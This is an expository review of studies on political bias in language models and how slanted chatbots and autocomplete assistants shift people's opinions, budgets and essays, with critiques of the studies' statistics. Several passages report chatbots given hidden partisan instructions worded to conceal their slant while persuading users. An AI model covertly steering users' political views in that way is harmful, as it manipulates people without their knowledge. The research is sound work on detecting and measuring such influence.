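OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers full answers. The company wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, wording each topic in five ways. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the most heated conservative version includes the complaint that the country is "being invaded". OpenAI found little or no bias in answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged ones. Charged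 liberal questions produced the most bias. So people who ask heated questions are the most likely to get a slanted answer, and they are probably among the least likely to notice the slant, because it matches their own.

### One vote, described twice

A change of wording can also reverse a model's own choice when the user has expressed no opinion at all. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine that every living person must choose option A or option B. They described the consequences in two ways:

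- Anyone who chooses A survives. Anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B.
- If more than 50% choose A, those who chose B die. If more than 50% choose B, everyone survives.

The rules are the same, except that the second wording doesn't cover an exact tie. Yet the models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. This 64.5-point gap is larger than the 50-point gap in the original disease problem, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's only went from 25% to 35%.

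The first wording states explicitly that A is safe. The second implies it but links only B with everyone surviving. The models seem to have responded to what each text stressed without inferring that the outcomes were the same, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students failed to add up their gambles.

Wang and Zhang used only one pair of wordings and asked for a single letter as the answer, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other choices. They also ran each model 20 times at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical, so the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of models than on the 3,280 responses. If advice to users is similarly sensitive to wording, someone choosing between two pension plans could get opposite recommendations depending on how they described the plans.

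### What counts as balanced

Researchers and companies now measure slant in several ways, using different definitions of balance. The most direct way is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and users trusted them more. This method defines balance as what users perceive as balanced, so it tests whether people notice that a text is slanted. It would miss a slant as subtle as the crime metaphor, which very few readers named as an influence.

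OpenAI has a model, GPT-5 thinking, grade answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The grader looks for five faults:

- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- amplifying the user's charged language
- dismissing the user's point of view
- refusing to answer without a good reason

A balanced answer has none of these faults. OpenAI wrote ideal answers as examples, but even those don't get a perfect score of zero. In October 2025 the company reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. An earlier version of GPT-4o wrote the history summaries that shifted opinions in Shu and colleagues' experiment, so a slant can affect readers even when it is mild by the grader's standards.

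OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of political answers could be biased under this estimate.

Anthropic measures balance by whether a model treats opposing requests equally. Each test pairs two requests, such as one for an essay supporting Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. A grader model checks whether both answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025, with 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

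Anthropic's scores have since risen. In April 2026 the company described its tests for the US midterms in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), and *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports scores of 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7. The latest score is 99%, for the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5. Anthropic posted it on 14 October, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site found no details of how many pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them.

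A model could score 99% and still have a default slant like the one in the history summaries. Paired requests compare answers to people on opposite sides of a topic, but a question such as "What happened in the Seattle General Strike?" has no opposite. A model could write equally good essays for the strikers and the employers, and still lean towards the strikers when someone asks what happened.

The grading also depends on judgement. Human graders agreed with one another on only 85% of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92%, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

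### Checking from outside

Detecting a change in slant is easier than measuring slant, because an auditor can compare a model's new answers with its old ones instead of with a neutral text. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, which makes this comparison simple. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell contrasts that openness with the opaque development of chatbots. Chatbot auditors therefore have to build their own record by asking a model the same questions every month, several times each, and saving the answers.

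The questions should resemble what people really ask. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), an audit for the 2026 Swedish election, fills in templates from real chat logs, such as "Write a report on X" and "Write a tweet on X". Most of these requests don't take a side, so they are suitable for finding a default slant. The auditor could then mix old and new answers, hide the dates, and ask raters from different parties which way each answer leans. If a model does the rating, the auditor needs to use the same version throughout, because a change in the rating model could look like a change in the chatbot.

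It would also help to ask both the company's app and the bare model that businesses use the questions. New instructions would be the likely cause if only the app's answers shifted, while new training would be more likely if both did.

Small audits can miss changes in how even-handed a model is. The Stochastic Parrot ran a test with 36 mirrored pairs, and a judge model from outside Anthropic rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A result of 34 out of 36 is consistent with a true rate from about 82% to 98%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 92%, an auditor would need about 550 pairs in each audit.

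Testing the effect on readers costs far more. An experiment would need about 800 people for each version to have the same four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 SD, the size of the default effect in the history study. Auditors would probably do best to monitor the text continuously and recruit readers only when it changes.

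## Budget advice from chatbots told to take a side

In the experiments by Fisher and colleagues, people talked with a slanted chatbot and then decided how to spend a city's money, whereas people who read the history summaries couldn't ask GPT-4o questions and had no decision to make. The budget decisions moved towards the chatbot's side, even when that side was the opposite of the person's own. Wise and colleagues later tried to show that framing alone can have this effect, but their chatbots were also told to persuade.

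### A mayor with money left over

Fisher and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly gave each of them a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Participants sent the chatbot 3 to 20 messages in each of two tasks.

In the first task, everyone discussed one obscure political topic that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and one that liberals usually support, such as zoning land for apartment buildings. People gave their opinion before and after each chat. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative and liberal chatbots each lowered both parties' support for the other side's topics. The conservative chatbot also raised Democrats' support for the conservative topics.

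The liberal chatbot did not detectably raise support for the liberal topics, probably because the neutral chatbot also raised it. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to favour these topics after talking with the neutral chatbot. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people had no party line to follow on such little-known issues. A Republican might like a wildlife law, for example, because it punishes traffickers.

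About 81% of the opening messages in this task were plain questions such as "What is multifamily zoning?" One Republican asked the conservative chatbot this question, and its definition included the claim that such rules often restrict the building of single-family homes. The participant first thought the idea would help people who can't afford to buy. The chatbot then brought up overcrowding, traffic and property values, and the participant went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing. They thanked the chatbot for raising points they hadn't thought of.

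In the second task, people played a mayor dividing leftover funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They entered a first budget, discussed it with the chatbot and entered a final one. The conservative version had hidden instructions to respond as "a radical right US Republican" who wanted more money for public safety and veterans, and to avoid words such as "conservative". The liberal version had matching instructions favouring education and welfare. Fisher and colleagues had also tried "far right", but found that "radical" hid the slant better.

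The average shifts were largest when the chatbot and the participant were on opposite sides. The table gives these shifts in percentage points of the budget, with 95% intervals.

| Department | Democrats, conservative chatbot | Clearly different from neutral? | Republicans, liberal chatbot | Clearly different from neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−6.0 to −5.3) | Yes | +5.0 (4.8 to 5.2) | Yes |
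| Welfare | −2.7 (−2.7 to −2.5) | No | +3.4 (3.3 to 3.5) | No |
| Public safety | +3.0 (2.8 to 3.2) | No | −6.6 (−6.8 to −6.4) | Yes |
| Veterans | +5.5 (5.3 to 5.7) | Yes | −1.8 (−2.0 to −1.6) | No |

Democrats moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans, and Republicans moved about 8% the other way.

The reported intervals are implausibly narrow. Each group had about 47 people, so an interval of ±0.2 points would mean that individual changes had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Yet some people in the paper's sample chats changed a department's share by 10 or 20 points. The true intervals must be several times wider, which would also explain why a shift of 3 points wasn't clearly different from the neutral group's.

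The table shows changes from people's first budgets, so the shifts include whatever effect a neutral chat would have had. Fisher and colleagues also compared the slanted chatbots with the neutral one. When the chatbot shared people's politics, results for all four departments differed significantly from the neutral group, compared with two out of four in each of the opposed pairings. One possible reason is that the neutral chatbot nudged people towards an even split, which would already have moved some of the Democrats' money to public safety.

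One Republican told the liberal chatbot that veterans mattered more than welfare and that welfare discouraged people from getting a job. Each time, the chatbot replied that it understood, then returned to education and welfare. In the end, the participant raised welfare from 10% to 20% and education from 30% to 40%, kept veterans at 30%, and took the money for both increases from public safety, which the participant had never mentioned. Other people argued back or lost patience, so this chat isn't typical of everyone, but it shows how someone can defend one priority and give way on another.

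These chatbots persuaded people without many facts. Their instructions banned exact numbers and limited each reply to fewer than six sentences, whereas the chatbots that changed opinions most in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used many facts. The tasks also differed, because almost half of the participants asked the budget chatbot for its opinion, and people who ask for advice have some reason to take it.

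### Similar techniques, different frames

Fisher and colleagues wanted to know what the slanted chatbots did differently, so they had GPT-4 label every budget conversation. It first looked for 23 persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority. The three versions didn't differ significantly in how often they used them, and a second list of techniques gave the same result. GPT-4 then looked for 15 types of frame, and here the versions differed clearly. These phrases are typical:

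| Conservative chatbot | Liberal chatbot |
|---|---|
| "the safety of our citizens" | "investing in education and welfare for a more equitable society" |
| "supporting our veterans who have sacrificed so much for our country" | "ensuring our most vulnerable residents have the support they need to thrive" |

The sentences in both columns have a similar structure and appeal to values, but they differ on who deserves help and why. The conservative chatbot differed most from the neutral one in how often it used frames about security, health and safety, and the merits of particular policies. The liberal chatbot differed most in how often it used frames about fairness and economics.

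The 15 types come from a codebook for news coverage. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) used it to label thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Earlier researchers had usually drawn up a new list of frames for each issue, which made issues hard to compare. The codebook's categories are meant to fit any policy. They include economic, morality, fairness and equality, crime and punishment, security and defence, and quality of life. An article can have several frames, and the coders also chose a primary one. Under this scheme, one of the two answers about the 20-mile speed limit would be labelled mainly health and safety, and the other mainly economic.

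People often disagree about which frame a text uses. Two coders read the same *Denver Post* editorial on immigration and agreed about which passages were economic, but one labelled the opening paragraph as policy and the other as public opinion. *Decoding News Narratives* (2024) reports overall agreement between coders of 0.60, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on which words carried a frame was far lower, between 0.08 and 0.23 depending on the issue. Card and colleagues argue that some of this disagreement is informative, because the same text can strike readers differently.

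Another criticism matters more for the budget chatbots. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that categories as broad as "economic" may not distinguish a frame from a topic. An article about taxes counts as economic whatever position it takes. Similarly, a chatbot told to seek more money for public safety has to talk about public safety, which the codebook places under health and safety. The difference in frames must therefore partly reflect which departments the chatbots were promoting.

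The evidence that the versions used the same techniques is also weaker than it seems. Differences this large would occur by chance only about 7% of the time, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers checked whether 5% of GPT-4's labels, from about 15 conversations, were reasonable, but didn't look for techniques it had missed.

We think the transcripts show that a slanted chatbot can sound much like a neutral one, because it needn't be pushier or more emotional. We can't tell from them whether the frames changed the budgets, because each slanted chatbot also recommended particular departments, and people might have followed that advice without any talk of sacrifice or fairness.

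### Who called the chatbot biased

Of the people given a slanted chatbot, 54% called it biased, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how many people said the same of the neutral chatbot. The paper doesn't report this, but its appendix has enough data to calculate it. Of the 299 participants, 195 correctly judged whether their chatbot was biased, and 101 of those had a slanted one. The other 94 were in the neutral group of 111, so 17 people (15%) wrongly called the neutral chatbot biased.

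| Chatbot | People | Called it biased |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 188 | 101 (54%) |
| Neutral | 111 | 17 (15%) |

This gives a d′ of about 1.1, so people could tell the difference fairly well. They did slightly better than the unaided readers who marked biased words in political statements (d′ of 0.96). An early version of the paper reported detection rates of 64% for Democrats and 67% for Republicans, but those figures include people who correctly judged the neutral chatbot.

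Even so, nearly half of the people who used a slanted chatbot missed the slant or didn't report it. The researchers also didn't ask participants which way the chatbot leaned, whether it was trying to persuade them, or whether their own views had changed.

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in opinions or budgets between people who noticed the bias and people who didn't. They concluded that noticing the bias didn't protect people. This is one of the paper's most quoted findings, but the evidence for it is poor.

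People weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Someone who read the replies closely, for instance, would have been more likely to notice the bias and also more exposed to the arguments. If noticing the bias made that person harder to persuade, it could cancel out the effect of the greater exposure. The question about bias also came at the end, so the chat's effect on people could have shaped their answers. Someone the chatbot had persuaded might well have called it fair.

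The groups were also small. Among Democrats with a slanted chatbot, 51 noticed the bias and about 43 didn't. With groups of that size, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 SD, which is as large as the effect of wording in the replicated disease problem. Noticing the bias could have halved the chatbot's influence without producing a significant result.

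The analysis also had a weakness that more participants wouldn't fix. Suppose noticing a chatbot's slant halves its influence. People who notice the conservative chatbot's slant will end up more liberal than those who don't, and people who notice the liberal chatbot's slant will end up more conservative. The paper's statistical models estimate a single effect of noticing across both chatbots, so these two differences would largely cancel, and the estimate would be near zero even though noticing reduced the influence of both. The models should have estimated the effect separately for each chatbot.

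The same problem affects the paper's more hopeful finding, that people who know more about AI are less easily swayed. This finding rests mainly on Democrats discussing the conservative topics. Those who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted less towards the conservative position, but the estimate again combines all the chatbots, so it could mean only that these Democrats became more liberal whichever chatbot they had. Fisher and colleagues describe the result as a hypothesis to test.

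A fair test would make a randomly chosen group of people suspicious. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) did this by warning some people that the model was biased. A later section covers such experiments.

### Three chatbots on defence spending

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether framing alone can change people's minds, without false claims or open partisanship. In the study, 336 Americans each discussed the US defence budget with one of three chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. One chatbot argued for cuts, one for more spending, and one was neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of spending before and after the chat, on a scale from 1 (cut substantially) to 8 (increase substantially).

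| Chatbot | Average change | Difference from neutral (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| For cuts | −0.44 | −0.19 (−0.55 to 0.16) |
| Neutral | −0.25 | |
| For more spending | +0.18 | +0.43 (0.09 to 0.78) |

The chatbot that argued for more spending had a clear effect of about 0.4 SD compared with the neutral one. The chatbot that argued for cuts did not differ significantly from the neutral one, though the interval includes a moderate effect. The paper's summary of findings says that both differed, relying partly on a separate test that found a significant fall within the cuts group. But preferences also fell in the neutral group, so some of that fall might have happened without any argument for cuts.

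As in the first experiment, even the neutral chatbot could influence what people considered. A balanced conversation about the defence budget naturally turns to what else the money could buy, and several people mentioned schools and health care after talking with the chatbot.

The experiment by Wise and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that framing alone can shift opinions. They told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user and told the neutral one to avoid persuading anyone, so either the persuading or the framing could have produced the difference from the neutral group. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an instruction to persuade was enough to move opinions without any particular frame.

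Both slanted chatbots were told to draw on fiscal conservatism without mentioning it. One was to encourage lower deficits and the other to defend essential spending, so they differed mainly in the conclusion they argued for. Comparing them therefore doesn't help test the effect of the frame. That would take two chatbots that argue for the same conclusion from different values.

The paper also says that all three chatbots gave the same facts. The published instructions could not have ensured this, since they contain no list of facts and the model wrote its own replies. In the chats, the chatbot told to favor cuts talked about moving money to education, while the one told to favor more spending talked about jobs and new technology. Choosing different considerations is still emphasis framing, but it changes the content of the replies as well as their moral tone.

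The experiment shows that a short conversation can influence people on a familiar issue. The first study used obscure topics, partly so that people wouldn't have firm views. Most Americans have already heard arguments about military spending, but the chatbot that argued for more of it still had an effect.

### Do opposed values backfire?

Wise and colleagues report that persuasion often backfired, moving people away from the chatbot's position, when that position clashed with their politics. They say that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, and that more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for more spending.

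Some people change their answer after any conversation, in either direction. The neutral group shows how many would have moved that way anyway.

| Possible backfire | After the opposed chatbot | After the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives who raised their preference | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals who lowered their preference | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

Among conservatives, three more people moved the "wrong" way after the opposed chatbot than after the neutral one. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about four times in ten, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 points less backfire than in the neutral group to 30 points more. Among liberals, slightly fewer people moved the "wrong" way after the opposed chatbot than after the neutral one.

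The claim about more than half of liberals comes from a different count. Of the 62 liberals who talked with the chatbot that argued for more spending, 32 (52%) did not change their preference at all. The share was higher with the neutral chatbot, at 50 of 68 (74%). Another 23 of the 62 raised their preference, as the chatbot had urged. Many liberals had started near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a backfire to show up, but the same was true in the neutral group.

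Some of the 12 conservatives may not have been resisting either. The paper describes eight of them as wanting more money for areas such as health care or infrastructure, which is close to what the chatbot argued for. Another participant agreed that the government should eliminate waste and wanted to spend the savings on stopping illegal immigration, but then raised their preference for defence. This participant seems more likely to have misunderstood what the scale measured than to have reacted against the argument.

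The paper's counts and averages also can't both describe the same answers. In the neutral group, 24 people raised their preference and 17 lowered it, yet the average fell by 0.25. The 17 drops would have to average more than three points to cause that fall, and the SD would then be larger than the paper reports. The study seems to have measured views on defence spending in two similar ways, so the counts and averages may come from different questions. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the backfire counts are weak evidence.

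Other research gives little reason to expect a backfire. Wise and colleagues cite a large series of experiments in which Wood and Porter found that correcting people's factual beliefs rarely strengthens them. Porter, commenting in Scientific American on newer chatbot studies, said people don't reject facts and evidence just because they conflict with prior beliefs. People could still respond differently to opposed values than to corrections, as Wise and colleagues argue, but their experiment doesn't show that they do. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, people with an opposed chatbot moved towards its side on average.

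Several conservatives got angry, and one swore at the chatbot repeatedly. People can get angry at a chatbot without changing their opinion, but these arguments are memorable in a transcript, which may be one reason backfire seems more common than it is.

### How to isolate the frame

Neither experiment separated the effect of the frame from that of the recommendation. *Just the Facts* (2026) used a design that could be adapted to do so. It started with an AI that talks people out of conspiracy theories and changed one feature at a time. Roughly halving the length of the replies made no clear difference, and neither did telling people the AI would try to persuade them. Only the version that argued without evidence was clearly less effective.

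For the mayor's budget, researchers could start with ten facts about the city, such as the number of burglaries, what they cost residents and how long people wait for the police. Every chatbot would have to give all ten and add no others. The experiment would then vary two things independently:

| | Told only to inform | Told to argue for more police funding |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frame | Opens with burglaries and describes the facts in terms of danger | The same, plus the recommendation |
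| Cost frame | Opens with spending and describes the facts in terms of money | The same, plus the recommendation |

The left-hand column tests framing alone. If people there gave the police more money after the safety frame than after the cost frame, framing would have changed their choices without a recommendation. If the frames made a difference only in the right-hand column, they would work by strengthening an argument. Comparing the two columns would show how much of the effect comes from the recommendation, which we can't learn from either existing experiment.

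A model could help write the messages. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), GPT-5 mini identified the codebook's frames in news articles and wrote search queries on the same topic that each stressed a different frame. Human raters should then check that the facts match, that the frames differ, and that the chatbots in the left-hand column never recommend anything. The last check matters because almost half of the users in the original budget task asked for opinions. A chatbot in that column would need a standard reply to these requests, such as offering to go over the facts again.

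Using several current models would be better than using one old one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which helps show whether a result depends on a single system.

Detecting a framing effect of 0.2 SD within one column would take about 400 people in each of the four groups, or 1,600 in total. Everyone should answer the same questions about what they noticed, including which way they thought the chatbot leaned.

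Testing for backfire would require a separate experiment with a neutral comparison group. If the true rates were 34% and 26%, as in the small sample of conservatives, researchers would need about 500 conservatives in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They should also choose people who start near the middle of the scale, so that they have room to move in either direction.

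## Writing suggestions that lean one way

Autocomplete offers to finish people's sentences in email programs and word processors. Its suggestions go straight into the user's own text, whereas a chatbot's argument arrives as a separate message that the user can answer or ignore. When researchers tested suggestions that favoured one side, people argued for that side more often in their writing, and their opinions then moved the same way. Most of them called the suggestions balanced, and warning them about the bias made no detectable difference.

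### An essay on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested text in favor of one view, either that social media is good or that it is bad.

Whenever a writer paused, the editor sent the text so far to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About a second and a half later, suggested text began to appear in grey after the cursor, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key. A hidden prompt before the writer's text instructed the model to explain why social media is good or bad. Its suggestions still tended to follow the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the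 writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side, as did 62% of its endings for sentences the writer had begun.

Five hundred other people judged the essays sentence by sentence. Among people who wrote alone, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. According to the paper, each assistant made people about twice as likely to argue its side. That estimate comes from a logistic regression, so "twice as likely" probably means twice the odds, which would have raised the shares to roughly 44% and 55%.

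The suggestions shifted the text by 0.34 SD even among people who took four to six minutes to write. The effect was nearly twice as large among those who finished in under 160 seconds, so some paid participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested words and accepted only 11.5% of their sentences whole.

Afterwards, everyone answered "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 SD, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 SD in the other direction. After a few minutes of writing, the two assistants' users were about 0.4 SD apart, a gap similar to that between readers of the liberal and conservative history summaries.

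### What people said about the assistant

The researchers then asked people with an assistant how much they agreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and that it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument".

| | Assistant shared the writer's view | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions weren't balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

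People the assistant contradicted were more likely to notice that it leaned one way, but less likely to think it had influenced them. Even in that group, more than half called the suggestions balanced, and only 15% said the assistant lacked expertise.

*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), an earlier study of film reviews, similarly found that writers whose opinion matched the slanted suggestions realised the system was biased only when the researchers told them. One writer had noticed that the suggestions were mostly negative, but assumed the system knew the film was bad.

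The questions in the social media experiment were rather crude. Someone could find a suggestion reasonable without finding it balanced, and the experiment had no neutral assistant for comparison, so we don't know how many people would call even a neutral one unbalanced. A writer who produced five sentences may also have seen too few suggestions to notice a pattern.

Jakesch and colleagues concluded that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence, but we think the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that opinions shifted. The assistant that favoured social media raised the share who called it good by 10 points, so as few as one person in ten may have changed their answer because of the assistant. At least one in five said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

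Better evidence comes from how the study measured people's earlier opinions. The researchers asked about these only at the end, in case asking before the task committed people to a position. Because the study assigned assistants at random, earlier opinions should have been about the same in every group. But the assistants shifted people's recollections of those opinions by 0.14 SD, more than half of the shift in current opinion. Some people seem to have adopted a new view and remembered it as their old one, as in Wolfe and Williams's study of beliefs about spanking. This also makes the table harder to interpret, since anyone who did so would count as having agreed with the assistant all along.

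### Five more topics

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Standardised tests in education | Death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
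| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Opinions measured | After writing | Weeks before, and after writing |
| Compared with | No assistant; a fixed list of the AI's arguments | No assistant; a warning before writing; a debriefing after it |

The suggestions were about 24 words each, longer than ordinary autocomplete. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from a question about whether the death penalty should be illegal. After a participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested text saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

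In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), the assistant moved people's views on testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. If answers had an SD of about 1.25, the shift would be nearly 0.4 SD, roughly twice the size of the effects in 2023. In the second experiment, people with an assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while people who wrote alone didn't move. The second result is more convincing because there is a record of people's earlier answers.

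Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", the same phrase as in 2023. Dolan reports that most people also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. The phrase is no clearer here than it was in 2023, but the opinions recorded weeks earlier allow a sharper test that compares how far each person's opinion moved with how far they thought it had.

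About 30% of people in the first experiment accepted no suggested words, and news accounts of the study say that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that those people's attitudes shifted, or only that the average shifted when they were included. If their attitudes hadn't shifted at all, an overall average shift of half a point would require everyone else to have shifted by an average of about 0.7 points.

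People also chose whether to accept any suggestions. Opponents of standardised tests were probably more likely to refuse pro-test suggestions, which would make the group that accepted none look less persuaded than it was. If that group still ended up more favourable to tests than people who wrote alone, the true effect on it may have been larger than it appeared.

### The warnings that failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected both to help because similar steps have protected people against misinformation.

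Published descriptions of the warning differ. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people to be careful because the AI was going to be biased, or had been. The article itself describes a warning about misinformation. Science News compares the wording to ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

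Someone warned about factual errors might reasonably accept the claim about the Eighth Amendment, because it is a legal opinion. A warning about bias is more relevant, but it is hard to act on without knowing the direction of the bias, and none of these descriptions mentions telling people that. The debriefing had a further obstacle, because someone who believes the assistant had no effect on them has no reason to correct for it.

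The result does not rule out a modest benefit from the warning. If the researchers divided the 1,097 people evenly between writing alone, the assistant, the warning and the debriefing, each group had about 275 people. They would then probably have detected a warning that halved a shift of 0.4 SD, but not one that cut it by a quarter. The result may therefore be compatible with *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, where warnings cut a chatbot's influence by 23% to 28%, though less easily with the 48% cut in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). A later section covers such interventions.

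Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning has to appear next to the suggestions, while people are writing.

### Why writing might change a mind

The first experiment weakens the simplest explanation, that the assistant changed opinions only by supplying arguments people hadn't thought of. One group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help, and their opinions moved less than those of people who wrote with the assistant.

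Comparing a list with an autocomplete tool doesn't rule out the possibility that people with the tool took in more of the arguments, because the two also differ in how closely people read them. Someone can skim a list before starting work, but a suggestion appears at the cursor, continues the sentence the person has just begun, and is followed by another a few seconds later.

A second explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe what they have written. Williams-Ceci described three versions of it to Dolan:

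- People notice that their essay goes further than their opinion did, find this uncomfortable and adjust the opinion (cognitive dissonance).
- People without a firm view work out what they think from what they wrote, much as an observer would (self-perception).
- Writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still there when the survey asks for an opinion (biased scanning).

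The fixed list doesn't let us tell which of these explanations is right. Biased scanning also partly overlaps with the first explanation, since both depend on which arguments come to mind, but in biased scanning it is the writing that brings them to mind. If people who refused every suggestion did change their views, self-persuasion can't depend on adopting the assistant's exact words.

A study could separate the effect of reading suggestions from the effect of writing with them by pairing participants. One person would write with the assistant, and the other would watch the same essay and suggestions appear at the same speed without writing anything. If both people's opinions shifted equally, reading would be enough to explain the shift.

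### Reacting to ideas

People who reject a suggestion still have to read it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The interviewer replayed each session and paused at suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking. Writers normally start by searching their memory for something to say, but these writers often started by asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion.

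Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing and divide it into three steps. First, the suggestion captures the writer's attention, often in the middle of a thought. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Next, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, using a low standard. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". Finally, the writer makes the text personal by rewording it or adding an example from their own life, but usually keeps the idea.

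That last step connects reactive writing to self-persuasion, because people tend to find arguments more convincing when they develop the arguments themselves. It may also explain why the influence is hard to notice. One participant denied being influenced because they had turned down some of the assistant's suggestions. Writers could reject any suggestion, but the assistant still determined which ideas they saw and therefore what was emphasized, as with other kinds of framing.

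People who noticed that the suggestions leaned one way were sometimes still influenced by them. One participant who disliked social media noticed that every suggestion was positive and responded by arguing against them. The essay stayed critical, but the suggestions still determined some of the topics it covered.

To see whether this happened on a larger scale, the researchers reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% faster, presumably because they spent time judging suggestions. A language model sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times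 the odds of writing about it in their own words.

These odds somewhat overstate the assistant's influence because it based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so someone who mentioned addiction would have got more suggestions about it. Comparing the two assistants avoids most of this problem, since people got one or the other at random, and the two groups' essays did cover different topics. The researchers themselves say their work is not strictly causal.

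Naaman told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This should help if reactive writing is the main cause of the shift, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

### Less influence than they thought?

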